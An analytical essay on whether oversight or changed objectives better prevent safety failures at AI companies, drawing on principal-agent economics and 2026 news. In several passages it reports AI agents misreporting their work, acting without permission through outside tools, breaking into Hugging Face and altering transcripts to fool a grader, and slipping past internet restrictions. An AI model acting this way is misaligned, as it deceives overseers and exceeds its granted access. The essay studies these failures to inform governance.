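# Oversight or Different Objectives: Two Remedies for Safety Failures at AI Companies

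## What oversight and objective-setting mean for an AI company

A safety failure at an AI company is a decision or omission that exposes other people to a risk the company knew about or could have found. Proposals for preventing such failures fall into two kinds, oversight and objective-setting. Oversight leaves the company's goals unchanged and gives someone else (a board, a trust, an auditor, a government) the means to monitor, approve, veto or punish what the company does. Objective-setting changes the goals, by changing what the company and its people gain from pursuing or what the law requires them to pursue. Its instruments include purpose clauses in the company's charter, ownership, pay, targets, limits on profit and the price of causing harm.

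In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that helps show where oversight and objective-setting differ. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than its predecessor on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model keeps to what people want of it. It did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and it went ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. The cancellation came one day before OpenAI's annual conference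 for software developers, customers for whom it competes with Anthropic.

Suppose a product manager at another company holds the same test results and wants to launch anyway. Under oversight, someone else reads the results and can stop her. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes an arrangement of this type, in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it reaches the public. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the staff's conclusions, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, may oversee them. But the manager in the example still gains from a launch, so she has reason to present the results favorably, and the veto's value depends on how well the committee understands what it reads.

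Objective-setting changes the manager's own incentives. Her bonus might no longer depend on an October launch, or the company might have to pay for any damage a deceptive agent does to a customer's systems. If the change succeeds, she holds the model back without anyone forbidding her to release it. Much of the effect would come earlier, in choices that rarely reach a committee, such as which tests her team runs and where it draws the line that Jain describes.

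### The chain of delegation

Economists treat the manager and the committee as a case of a general problem. One party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has interests or information of his own. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, argued that when both look to their own advantage, the agent will not always act in the principal's best interests. The principal can narrow the gap with suitable incentives and with monitoring. The agent can also spend resources on guarantees of good conduct, or on assurance that he will compensate the principal for harm, which Jensen and Meckling call bonding. Some divergence will usually remain, and its cost to the principal is the residual loss. Their definition adds these up:

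agency cost = monitoring + bonding + residual loss

For a model release, monitoring covers the tests, the reviewers' time and the delay. Bonding covers the company's published safety commitments and whatever it spends to make them credible. The residual loss is the harm from releases that should have been stopped, plus the benefit lost from good releases that reviewers stopped. Eliminating the residual loss would usually add more to monitoring and bonding than it would save, so a sensible principal tries to minimize the sum of all three.

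An AI company is in the middle of a long chain of such relationships. The public delegates to a legislature, which writes the law and leaves its application to a regulator. The regulator relies on the company's board to keep it within the law. The board appoints executives, the executives direct teams, and the teams build AI systems that act on behalf of users. Investors are a second principal at the level of the board, with their own claim on what the executives do. Jensen and Meckling expected agency costs at every level of an organisation, although they analysed only the link between owners and top managers.

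The last link, in which the AI is itself an agent, is new. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) applies the same framework to AI systems, with the AI as agent and the user, the designer, the company or an affected outsider as principal. An employer would recognise GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults, misreporting its work and exceeding its authority, in a human agent. In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, the agents then tried to trick the automated grader by altering the transcripts of their actions. OpenAI is thus both the public's agent and a principal that has trouble monitoring its own agents.

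Reducing misalignment between two parties can leave misalignment between others unchanged or make it worse. Giving executives shares is the standard way to align their interests with those of investors, but it doesn't align investors' interests with the public's. LaCroix therefore treats the question of whose interests matter as a separate source of misalignment, alongside badly specified objectives and unequal information.

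In this literature, board oversight separates the people who initiate and carry out a decision from those who ratify and monitor it. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that organisations as different as partnerships and nonprofits control agency problems this way. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989) turned the two remedies into testable propositions. An agent is more likely to serve the principal when the contract rewards outcomes, because then both gain from the same actions. The agent is also more likely to do so when the principal has the information to verify the agent's behaviour, and a board of directors is one way of getting it.

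Some works treat pay as oversight and others treat it as objective-setting. Jensen and Meckling use "monitoring" broadly enough to include compensation policy, budget limits and operating rules. Pay fits better under objective-setting, because it changes what the manager stands to gain and doesn't require anyone to inspect her individual decisions. Someone still has to measure the outcome that earns the reward. Eisenhardt points out that outcomes depend partly on luck, so tying pay to them also shifts risk onto the person being paid.

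### Conflict, competence and competition

Suppose the manager's company releases its model, and the model damages a customer's systems. Whether oversight or different objectives would have helped depends on why the company released the model.

The people whose decisions led to a safety failure may have known of the danger and preferred the revenue. Objective-setting addresses the cause of this conflict of goals. Eisenhardt observes that an agent who shares the principal's goals behaves as the principal would like whether or not anyone monitors him. Oversight can limit the effects of a conflict without removing it, if the overseer has enough information. In the idealised model that LaCroix describes, a principal with the same information as the agent can write a contract that secures good conduct even when their goals differ. The case for changing a company's objectives is therefore strongest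 when outsiders have the least information about its conduct.

Alternatively, the deciders wanted a safe release but did not know that the model was unsafe, and better goals would not have given them this information. LaCroix notes that an agent with exactly the principal's incentives can still act against her wishes because the agent lacks information, and concludes that conflicting goals are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Such a competence problem calls for more and better information, such as from a second team of testers, outside evaluators, or reports of incidents at other companies. Oversight can supply this information if the overseer knows something that the company does not, but a board of generalists who read the same test summary as the executives adds little.

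OpenAI describes the Hugging Face break-in largely in terms of competence. It says the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) alone. It has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and begun to monitor all internal tool use by its models. This was an information remedy, and there is some sign that it works. When another agent later used a gap in the internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, the new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to the company's account in Mint, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models.

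But the same history also fits a conflict between speed and safety. Testing a sandbox against a very capable model takes time, and a team rewarded for speed has less reason to look for the hole. Incentives can keep a team ignorant of a risk, which is why the definition of a safety failure includes risks that a company could have found. To distinguish a conflict from simple ignorance, an investigator has to ask what the staff would have lost by looking.

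Competition is a third explanation. Managers may know the risk and want to avoid it, yet expect a rival to take their customers if they wait. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. If competition is the cause, reforming a single company will achieve little, because a stricter board or a more public-spirited chief executive slows that company and the business moves to a less careful one. A measure that applies to all the rivals at once would help, and it can belong to either remedy: a regulator with power over every developer, or a liability rule that raises the cost of harm for all of them.

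Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for oversight in an essay of September 2026. He said regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective way to slow development, because regulation also covers companies that would not cooperate voluntarily. His plan, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with employee-like access and check whether it follows the practices it claims. Companies in democratic countries would then adopt common standards, and governments would coordinate after that. The American Conservative objects that such rules would create a cartel, since only large incumbents could bear the burden, and that the evaluators Amodei favours appear to have ties to Anthropic. The second objection applies to oversight in general, because an overseer needs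 to be independent of the companies it inspects.

Blaming competitive pressure also suits the companies, because it puts the fault outside them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, partly rejected this excuse. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and that companies need not wait for legislation. OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra launch gives his position some support, since no law required it. But the circumstances were unusual. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* notes that Amodei had called for a slowdown earlier that month and that Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed the call. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that AI executives were due to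 meet President Trump the following day. Sincere concern for safety, an effective internal review and a wish to look responsible that week would each have led to the same decision, so we cannot tell from the episode which of them was responsible.

### Measures on the border

Liability is mainly a form of objective-setting, although it resembles punishment, which belongs to oversight. A company that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a financial reason to prevent it, even if its managers care only about profit and no official ever reviews a release. Liability still depends partly on oversight, because somebody must detect the harm, trace it to the model and bring a claim. The incentive also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and any loss beyond that point gives its managers no further reason for care. Amodei warned that within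 six to twelve months, misaligned agents might be able to cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A purpose clause changes a company's objective by law. The Delaware Code defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company intended to produce a public benefit and to operate responsibly and sustainably (*Public benefit corporation defined*, 2024). Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter (*Duties of directors*, 2024).

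Few people can enforce this broad duty. *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*, a section of the Code, requires plaintiffs to own together at least 2 percent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the threshold would be $10 billion of stock. Members of the public whom an unsafe model could harm have no right to sue under this section, and the 2018 text of *Duties of directors* states that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Enforcement thus rests with stockholders, whose own returns are one of the three things directors must balance. Publicity might make up for some of this, but under the Delaware Code a company must publish its regular report on the benefit only if its charter or bylaws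 require it.

A purpose clause therefore does more to protect a director who wants to hold a model back than to compel one who doesn't. It can bind an unwilling board only if someone has both the power to enforce it, through enough shares or another right granted by the charter, and a reason to do so.

### The company as a misaligned agent

Several writers compare companies with the AI systems they build and call companies misaligned. Organisational misalignment, in this sense, is a lasting gap between what an organisation actually pursues and what its principals or the public want from it. Jensen and Meckling would have distrusted the term. They saw a firm as a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts, with behaviour like that of a market, and thought it a mistake to attribute motivations and intentions to it. Their warning is useful when considering remedies, because "changing the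 company's objective" has to mean changing what particular people may do, must do or gain by doing. A mission statement that changes none of these is unlikely to change a release decision.

O'Reilly (2023) argues in *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* that companies already pursue one overriding goal, shareholder value, at the expense of human welfare. The executives and directors who are supposed to restrain them hold stock options, so they have the same "reward function" (the quantity that an AI system learns to maximise) as the company they oversee. He concludes that environmental and social commitments will remain an afterthought until the main objective changes, and that AI systems will inherit the objectives of the companies that make them.

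O'Reilly's mechanism is plausible for directors with large shareholdings, but it does not apply to a salaried regulator or a trustee without stock. It also suggests a simpler fix than a new corporate purpose, which is to pay the overseers differently. But in one of his own examples, Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, successfully lobbied regulators to limit the risk warnings planned for doctors, and the regulators did not need to own Purdue stock to give way. O'Reilly does not choose between the remedies, since he also wants registration of powerful models, regular disclosure and auditing.

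In *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI*, Casper compares the two point by point. Large AI developers answer to investors and customers, whose interests differ from those of humanity. They seek money, computing power and political influence, and they disclose information selectively. They have also resisted correction. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people modify its goals or switch it off, and Casper regards that episode as a clear case of an institution that was not corrigible. He does not argue for shutting the companies down, and he accepts that they differ from AI systems in many ways.

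A researcher at Google DeepMind, who declared his employer as a conflict of interest, replied in the comments that most of these charges would apply equally to individual AI safety researchers. On this view, a standard that nearly everybody fails gives no particular reason to worry about the companies. Casper accepted that the charges apply to individuals too, but answered that they have far less intelligence, money and power than the companies, and that a slight error in a goal does little harm until something powerful pursues it. This reply is sound, but it means that mixed motives and selective disclosure no longer set AI companies apart as especially misaligned, and the argument now rests on their scale. Another commenter added that some individuals, including Altman, are powerful enough for the same concern to apply.

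A large, powerful institution can follow a mandate that outsiders set for it, as the Federal Reserve shows. Congress has given the Fed the goal of maximum employment and stable prices. The Fed has great power over the economy and makes mistakes, but it mostly pursues that goal within the law. If an AI system with the same powers behaved as well, most researchers would consider its alignment a success.

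The Federal Reserve example applies only partly to AI companies. The Federal Reserve has no competitor that gains when it is cautious, and its officials do not get richer by neglecting inflation. Congress can see roughly how well the bank is doing from regular public statistics on employment and prices, whereas the safety of an unreleased model is visible mainly to the company that built it. The bank's record is evidence for combining a clear objective with informed oversight, but under conditions that AI companies do not now share.

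## What principal-agent theory predicts about each remedy

In the simplest formal model of delegation, an employee has one task, and his employer sees only a measure of the result, which equals his effort, t, plus random noise with variance σ². She pays him a fixed salary plus a share α of the measured result. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to her. His effort costs him ½ct², where c describes how steeply the cost rises. He adds effort until its marginal cost, ct, equals his share, so he chooses t = α/c.

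A larger share buys more effort, but it also exposes his income to the noise. If r is his aversion to risk, that exposure costs him ½rα²σ², and the employer has to raise his salary to compensate. The total value that the two of them can divide is therefore α/c − α²/(2c) − ½rα²σ², which is greatest when

α = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses this result as a benchmark. If r and c both equal 1 and σ² is 4, the best share is 0.2. If better tests then reduce σ² to 1, the best share rises to 0.5, effort rises with it, and the total value goes from 0.10 to 0.25, so the tests are worth buying at any price below 0.15.

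Monitoring and incentives are complements in this model, since better measurement makes stronger incentives worthwhile. A company that wants to pay its managers for safe releases should first find out how well it can measure safety, because the best bonus is close to zero if the measure is very noisy.

### Two tasks, one of them hard to measure

Most jobs have several parts, and rewarding the part that is easy to measure draws effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. Economists call this the multitask problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics replied that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which standard tests miss. The critics can be right in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a fixed salary is sometimes the best contract even when the test scores are perfectly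 accurate.

A small example shows how this could happen at an AI company. Staff divide their attention between capability effort, t1, which makes a model more able, and safety effort, t2, which goes into finding out how it could cause harm. Zero is what they would do unprompted, so a negative t2 means that they do less safety work than they would have done without any reward. Their cost is

C = ½t1² + ½t2² + ½t1t2

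The last term makes the tasks compete, because each extra unit of capability effort raises the marginal cost of safety effort by half a unit. If the company pays α1 per unit of capability effort and α2 per unit of safety effort, staff work at each task until its marginal cost equals its reward:

t1 + ½t2 = α1

t2 + ½t1 = α2

Solving the two equations gives

t1 = (4α1 − 2α2)/3

t2 = (4α2 − 2α1)/3

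With a reward of 1 for capability and nothing for safety, staff effort is 1.33 on capability and −0.67 on safety. Staff neglect safety because the bonus makes their time more valuable when spent on capability, not because they oppose safety or were told to neglect it.

The table compares some responses. Net value is what both efforts are worth to the company, assuming each unit of either is worth 1, minus the staff's cost of effort. It leaves out the costs of measurement, enforcement and bearing risk.

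| Arrangement | Capability effort | Safety effort | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability reward of 1 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Capability reward of 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.17 |
| Capability reward of 1, safety reward of 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Capability reward of 1, enforced rule that t2 may not fall below 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Capability reward of 1, staff who value safety at 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward of 1 for each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

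Halving the capability reward halves the damage to safety, but also halves capability effort. The company can do this without measuring safety. If it cannot measure safety but measures capability exactly, its best capability reward is B1 − ½B2, where B1 and B2 are the values it places on a unit of capability effort and a unit of safety effort. With both values at 1, this gives the 0.5 in the table. If safety is worth twice as much as capability, the best reward is zero and the company should pay a fixed salary. The company does need to get B2 right. If it counts only its own losses from an accident, it will set B2 lower than the public would, and will set the capability reward too high.

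A safety reward of 0.5 changes the second equation to t2 + ½t1 = 0.5, which gives a capability effort of 1 and a safety effort of 0. But the reward requires someone to measure safety effort, and the measure is noisy. If staff have a risk aversion of 1 and the measure has a variance of 4, the reward imposes a risk cost of 0.5, which cancels the whole net value. To set the reward correctly, the company must also know how strongly capability work crowds out safety work. A reward of 0.25 would leave safety effort at −0.33.

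An enforced rule that t2 may not fall below 0 produces the same efforts. Staff would like to cut safety effort but can't, so t2 is 0 and the first equation reduces to t1 = 1. An inspector needs less information than whoever sets pay, because he only has to tell whether staff have fallen below the minimum. But someone has to set that minimum correctly, and the rule gives staff no reason to exceed it. Staff would also gain 0.17 by breaking the rule, which is the difference between what they earn net of effort with the rule and without it. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 0.33 to deter them.

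Staff who themselves value each unit of safety effort at 0.5 behave exactly as if the company paid them 0.5 for it, but no one has to measure anything and no one bears risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that in the limiting case, where principal and agent share one objective, the best incentive payment is zero. The difficulty shifts to recruitment, because applicants have a strong reason to claim they care about safety. If the company hires people who only claim to care, safety effort falls to −0.67, and the company has no measure that would reveal the fall.

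Combining the remedies can be more efficient than relying on one. The gain from breaking the rule is α1²/6, so halving the capability reward, α1, cuts that gain to a quarter of its size, from 0.17 to 0.04. An inspector who can impose only small penalties might therefore be able to enforce the rule only at the lower reward. In a related conclusion, Holmstrom and Milgrom interpret the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response when good performance is hard to measure and reward.

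Principal-agent theory also supports dividing work into different jobs. In a model with two employees, the employer does best to give the easily measured tasks to one and the hard-to-measure tasks to the other, with strong incentives only for the person whose work she can measure. This supports having a separate safety team on fixed salaries, whose members lose no pay if they spend a month on a test that finds no fault. But this works only for tasks that a company can separate. A separate safety team cannot supply the care that an engineer must take while building a model.

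### Behaviour, results or shared values

The rule, the bonus and the staff's own values correspond to three means of control that Ouchi distinguished in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979). According to Ouchi, which of them an organisation can use depends on whether it understands how actions lead to results and whether it can measure the results.

Managers in a tin-can factory know exactly which steps produce a good can, so they can watch the steps instead of the cans. The owner of a fashion boutique doesn't know what makes a good buyer but can count sales and unsold dresses, so she monitors those results. The managers of the Apollo moon programme could have used either method, but they chose to watch every step because a single failure would have been intolerable. A corporate research laboratory can use neither, since no set of rules guarantees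 a discovery and the value of a discovery may take decades to appear. Ouchi argued that laboratories therefore depend on what he called clan control, in which members share values because the laboratory admits only people already shaped by long professional training.

An AI company contains more than one of these situations. Connecting an untested agent to the open internet is a known hazard, and a rule against it works as it would in a factory. Preventing a new training method from producing a model that deceives its users is more like laboratory work, since nobody can list the steps required and the harm may appear long after bonuses are paid. In that case, the theory favours hiring people who care whether the model deceives users. But Ouchi stressed that a clan, a group governed by shared values, copes badly with turnover and a mixed workforce. It also corrects its errors slowly. A company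 that doubles its staff in a year can hardly count on newcomers to absorb its values in time.

Close monitoring can also damage employees' values. Ouchi expected explicit surveillance to offend people's sense of autonomy and leave them merely compliant and in need of still more supervision. In the two-task example, if a rule reduced the staff's own concern for safety, more of their safety effort would have to come from the rule.

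*Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans* (Ouchi, 1980) argues that markets work well when goals conflict but performance is easy to judge, clans when performance is hard to judge but goals agree, and bureaucracies when both problems are moderately severe. None of the three suits an organisation in which goals conflict sharply and performance is very hard to judge, such as a company under strong commercial pressure working on risks that nobody can yet measure.

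### Formal and real authority

A veto is useful only if its holder knows when to use it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board may have full formal authority over a model release and still approve whatever the staff propose, because it knows too little to make a better decision.

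In their model, a principal and an agent each investigate a set of possible projects. The principal learns what they are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e. If the principal learns, she picks the project she likes best, with a value to her of 1. If only the agent learns, he proposes the project he likes best and she accepts it, which gives her a fraction k of that value on average. The closer their interests, the higher k. If neither learns, nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, she can expect

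E + (1 − E)·e·k

Suppose that a safety committee understands one proposal in five (E = 0.2), the staff understand nine in ten, and k, which measures how well the staff's objectives match the committee's, is 0.5. The committee's expected payoff is then 0.56. It makes the real decision in 20 percent of cases, and the staff make it in 72 percent. More oversight that raised E to 0.5 would increase the payoff to 0.73 if the staff's effort stayed the same. Changing the staff's objectives so that k rose to 0.9 would instead increase it to 0.85. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why a committee that understands few of the proposals it reads should care about the objectives of the staff who write them.

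Oversight and objective-setting are substitutes here but were complements in the one-task model. A further unit of E is worth 1 − e·k to the committee, which falls from 0.55 to 0.19 as k rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The models differ in how the principal uses her information. In the one-task model, measuring results makes a reward for those results more precise. Here, checking proposals one by one matters less when the people making them already want what the checker wants.

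Oversight also reduces initiative. An agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so e falls as E rises. Aghion and Tirole limit this claim to cases where someone has to discover the right action. When both sides know in advance which action is wrong, as with embezzlement, more monitoring unambiguously improves conduct. By the same reasoning, inspections should work well against breaches of known safety rules, while heavy-handed review of research plans could discourage staff from looking for unknown risks.

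The committee accepts proposals it doesn't understand because, in the basic model, even the agent's favourite project does the principal no harm. That assumption doesn't fit the release of a dangerous AI model. Aghion and Tirole consider a variant in which one project would cause the principal a loss and the agent can supply evidence that she can verify. An uninformed principal can then refuse every proposal until the agent shows that it is not the harmful one. This restores some of her formal authority, provided that refusal is the default and she can check the evidence. A committee therefore has much more power if launches are blocked until it receives a reason to allow them than if it must find a reason to stop them.

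Overload and urgency shift real authority towards the staff. A superior with many projects learns less about each, and when a product has a short life, delay destroys more of its value, so she looks at it briefly or not at all. An agent whose favourite project differs from hers might hold the proposal back until little time remains, although a late proposal could also arouse her suspicion. Aghion and Tirole find that when interests diverge widely, a subordinate prefers to keep his superior ignorant, because what she learns helps her to overrule him. The committee then learns least when it has most reason to intervene.

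### The costs that overseers create

Reducing the agent's freedom exposes the organisation to the principal's errors. In principal-cost theory, a branch of corporate law, a firm's best structure minimises the sum of the costs that arise from managers' control and from investors' control. Either party can cause both conflict costs and competence costs. Moving control from managers to investors lowers the costs managers cause and raises the costs investors cause. The best division of control differs from firm to firm.

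A board that oversees AI researchers has the same difficulty as an investor who hires a stock-picker because he knows nothing about shares. When the portfolio does badly, he knows too little to judge whether she is incompetent or unlucky. He may keep a bad stock-picker or dismiss a good one, and if he demands constant reports, he distracts her without learning much. The board's difficulty grows with the complexity of the technology.

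Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* applies the distinction to mission guardians, people who hold power over a company to protect its public mission and have no duty to put investors first. They may have weaker conflicts of interest than the founders and investors, but they know less about the product. Giving them control then reduces the conflict problem but worsens the competence problem.

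Principal-cost theory supports a policy that is too permissive for AI safety. Its adherents want lawmakers to presume that each firm has chosen an efficient structure unless there is a clear market failure, and they measure efficiency by the value of the firm. Harm to people outside the firm is a standard case of market failure. A structure that is best for an AI company's investors and managers can be bad for everyone else, so the theory's list of costs is more useful than its presumption of efficiency.

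### Liability against regulation

A government can change a company's objective by making it pay for harm, or it can oversee the company by prescribing precautions. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two using four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

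Liability has an advantage over regulation when the company understands its activity better than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm will look for the cheapest effective precaution, while a regulator with poor information may demand the wrong one. This argument is weaker if the company doesn't understand the risk either. Liability also often costs less to run, at least for rare accidents, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while inspectors have to examine safe and unsafe products alike.

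The remaining tests favour regulation when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has a model that could cause $100 billion of damage, and a safety programme would cut the probability of that damage from 2 percent to 1 percent. The programme would reduce society's expected harm by $1 billion. But the company can lose no more than its $10 billion, so its own expected saving is $100 million. The saving falls to $50 million if victims would win only half of all cases, perhaps because they cannot trace the damage to the model. A purely profit-seeking company would then refuse to spend $200 million on the programme, although society would gain five times that amount.

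In the 1983 version of his article, Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. Advanced AI seems to belong in this group because it could cause more harm than a company could pay for, but outsiders know little about unreleased models, which counts against regulating them directly. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell 1984) addresses this combination. In that model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some companies escape suit or cannot pay. Neither is always better than the other, and using both is generally an improvement. A regulator can require the precautions he knows about, and the threat of damages gives the company a reason to take some that he doesn't.

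### One objective or several

Changing a company's objective raises the question of how many objectives it should have. Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argued that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension, and that purposeful behaviour therefore needs a single measure of success. He chose the firm's long-run market value. Managers who must serve several groups without a rule for trading off their interests can defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever group it helped. Jensen made the same objection to the balanced scorecard, a management tool that tracks several measures. He thought managers could use it to learn what creates value, but he opposed using it to set pay, because without a single score nobody can clearly tell good performance from poor.

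A company can value several things and still maximise one quantity if someone fixes the weights, as with the values B1 and B2 in the two-task example. Managers are left unaccountable when there are no weights. A public benefit corporation is open to this criticism if nobody specifies how much weight its directors must give to each interest they balance.

Jensen's case for market value in particular is that social welfare is maximised when every firm maximises its value, but he says this holds only without monopoly or externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the transaction. The risk from an unsafe AI model is largely an externality.

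In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argue that maximizing market value can leave shareholders worse off by their own standards, because they have ethical and social concerns as well as financial ones. They argue that the traditional answer, that companies should earn money and leave owners to give it to good causes, works only when owners can undo the harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a retailer sells high-capacity magazines for guns, and a shareholder who worries about mass shootings may find that her share of the profit buys far less safety than not selling the magazines would have. They propose that shareholders vote on such policies and that managers follow the result.

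The argument seems stronger for AI than for most products, since no donation by a shareholder could reverse a catastrophic release. Pursuing shareholder welfare also gives managers a principal to answer to, which partly addresses Jensen's concern about accountability. But a person who owns no shares still counts only as far as shareholders care about her, and a large corporate investor may vote for its own commercial advantage.

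A company can also maximise its market value subject to a safety standard that it may not breach. The rule that t2 may not fall below 0 has this form. Managers remain accountable for a single number, and an overseer checks only whether the company meets the standard. This avoids the vagueness that Jensen disliked without assuming that market value captures everything. However, somebody outside the management has to set and enforce the standard.

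### What an objective leaves out

No contract or bonus scheme covers every situation, for reasons Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. The parties cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time and money, and a court cannot enforce a term if nobody can verify a breach. Sometimes one side stays silent about a gap because raising it would reveal something useful to the other. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute faulty reward functions in AI systems to the same causes and conclude that such faults are routine and largely unavoidable.

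In one illustration, a robot that earns its reward by carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase in its path, because the reward function covers only boxes. A human worker on the equivalent contract would walk around the vase, because she knows that her employer would object, that she might lose her job or her reputation, and that she would feel bad about breaking it. Law and custom fill the gap in her contract, and a company that replaces staff with AI agents loses some of this protection. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that the usual substitutes of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will be enough. They may not work well on agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale humans cannot supervise.

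Strong optimisation makes omissions from an agent's objective more harmful. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a person who values several features of the world and an agent whose objective covers only some of them. Because limited resources force a trade-off between features, the agent keeps taking resources from the omitted features to increase those its objective covers. They give conditions under which indefinite optimisation of any such incomplete objective drives the person's overall welfare arbitrarily low.

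The two-task example has a mild version of the same problem. When the company rewards only capability, staff give up half a unit of safety for every unit of capability, however little safety remains. If each further loss of safety does more harm than the last, a unit of safety eventually becomes worth more than two of capability, and raising the reward further makes matters worse. An incomplete objective that is fairly harmless in a small company with weak incentives can thus be dangerous in a large one with strong incentives.

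Both remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine need someone to supervise the objective. The designer can hold the omitted features close to their starting values, which resembles a rule, or the person can keep revising the objective as she sees its effects. Economists reach a similar conclusion about contracts between people. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone must have the right to decide, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield report the standard result that this right should go to the party whose uncontractible choices most affect the joint outcome. In an AI company, that party could well be the management. But the joint outcome in these models is the contracting parties' profit, and including the public's losses could change who should have the right to decide.

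### Several principals, competition and self-interested overseers

Most of these models have one principal, but a principal who controls only part of the staff's rewards cannot set the staff's objective alone. Suppose a cautious board halves the capability reward from 1 to 0.5, and investors then offer stock options that bring it back to 1. Staff respond to the total, so safety effort returns to −0.67.

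Adding principals does not reliably increase oversight. Aghion and Tirole show that when several owners share the benefit of investigating, each may leave the work to the others. If their objectives differ, a veto becomes more likely and each has more reason to check for herself, but the agent may be able to play one off against another. Influence also comes from outside the formal structure. Weiss points out that whoever supplies a startup's money, computing power or knowledge can press its mission guardians to give way if the company would otherwise fail, even if those guardians want only what the public wants. Some of these suppliers are large technology firms that invest mainly for early access to new products, and a cap on profits does little to change what they want.

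The two-task example leaves out competition, but we can represent part of its effect as a higher reward for capability. Suppose that a race with rivals raises this reward from 1 to 2. If the company still pays 0.5 for safety, or if its staff still value safety at 0.5, safety effort falls from 0 to −0.67. The enforced rule keeps it at 0, but the gain from breaking the rule rises from 0.17 to 0.67. Fixed bonuses and good intentions therefore become less effective as the race intensifies, while a rule keeps working as long as its penalties rise with the gain from breaking it. A race also shortens the time in which a new model is worth selling, which encourages the cursory reviews that Aghion and Tirole predict for urgent decisions. This analysis does not cover the case in which a rule binds one company and its customers move to another.

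In these models, the overseer usually wants only a good outcome. *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) presents a framework for the opposite case, in which principals impose costs on a firm and draw private benefits from their influence over it. It starts from Jensen and Meckling's sole owner, who reduces his firm's value by taking part of it as perks.

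Safety overseers have other kinds of private interests. An official who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit when useful products arrive early will reject too much. A trustee who hopes to be reappointed by the people she oversees will approve too much. Each is also an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying a reviewer for each model he clears, for example, would lead him to put less effort into the quality of his reviews.

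## What AI companies' charters and control rights require

OpenAI and Anthropic have written both remedies, oversight and different objectives, into their corporate documents. Each company gives power over its board to a body outside management, and each has changed what its directors must pursue or what its owners can earn. Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company and has no such arrangements.

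### OpenAI's profit cap

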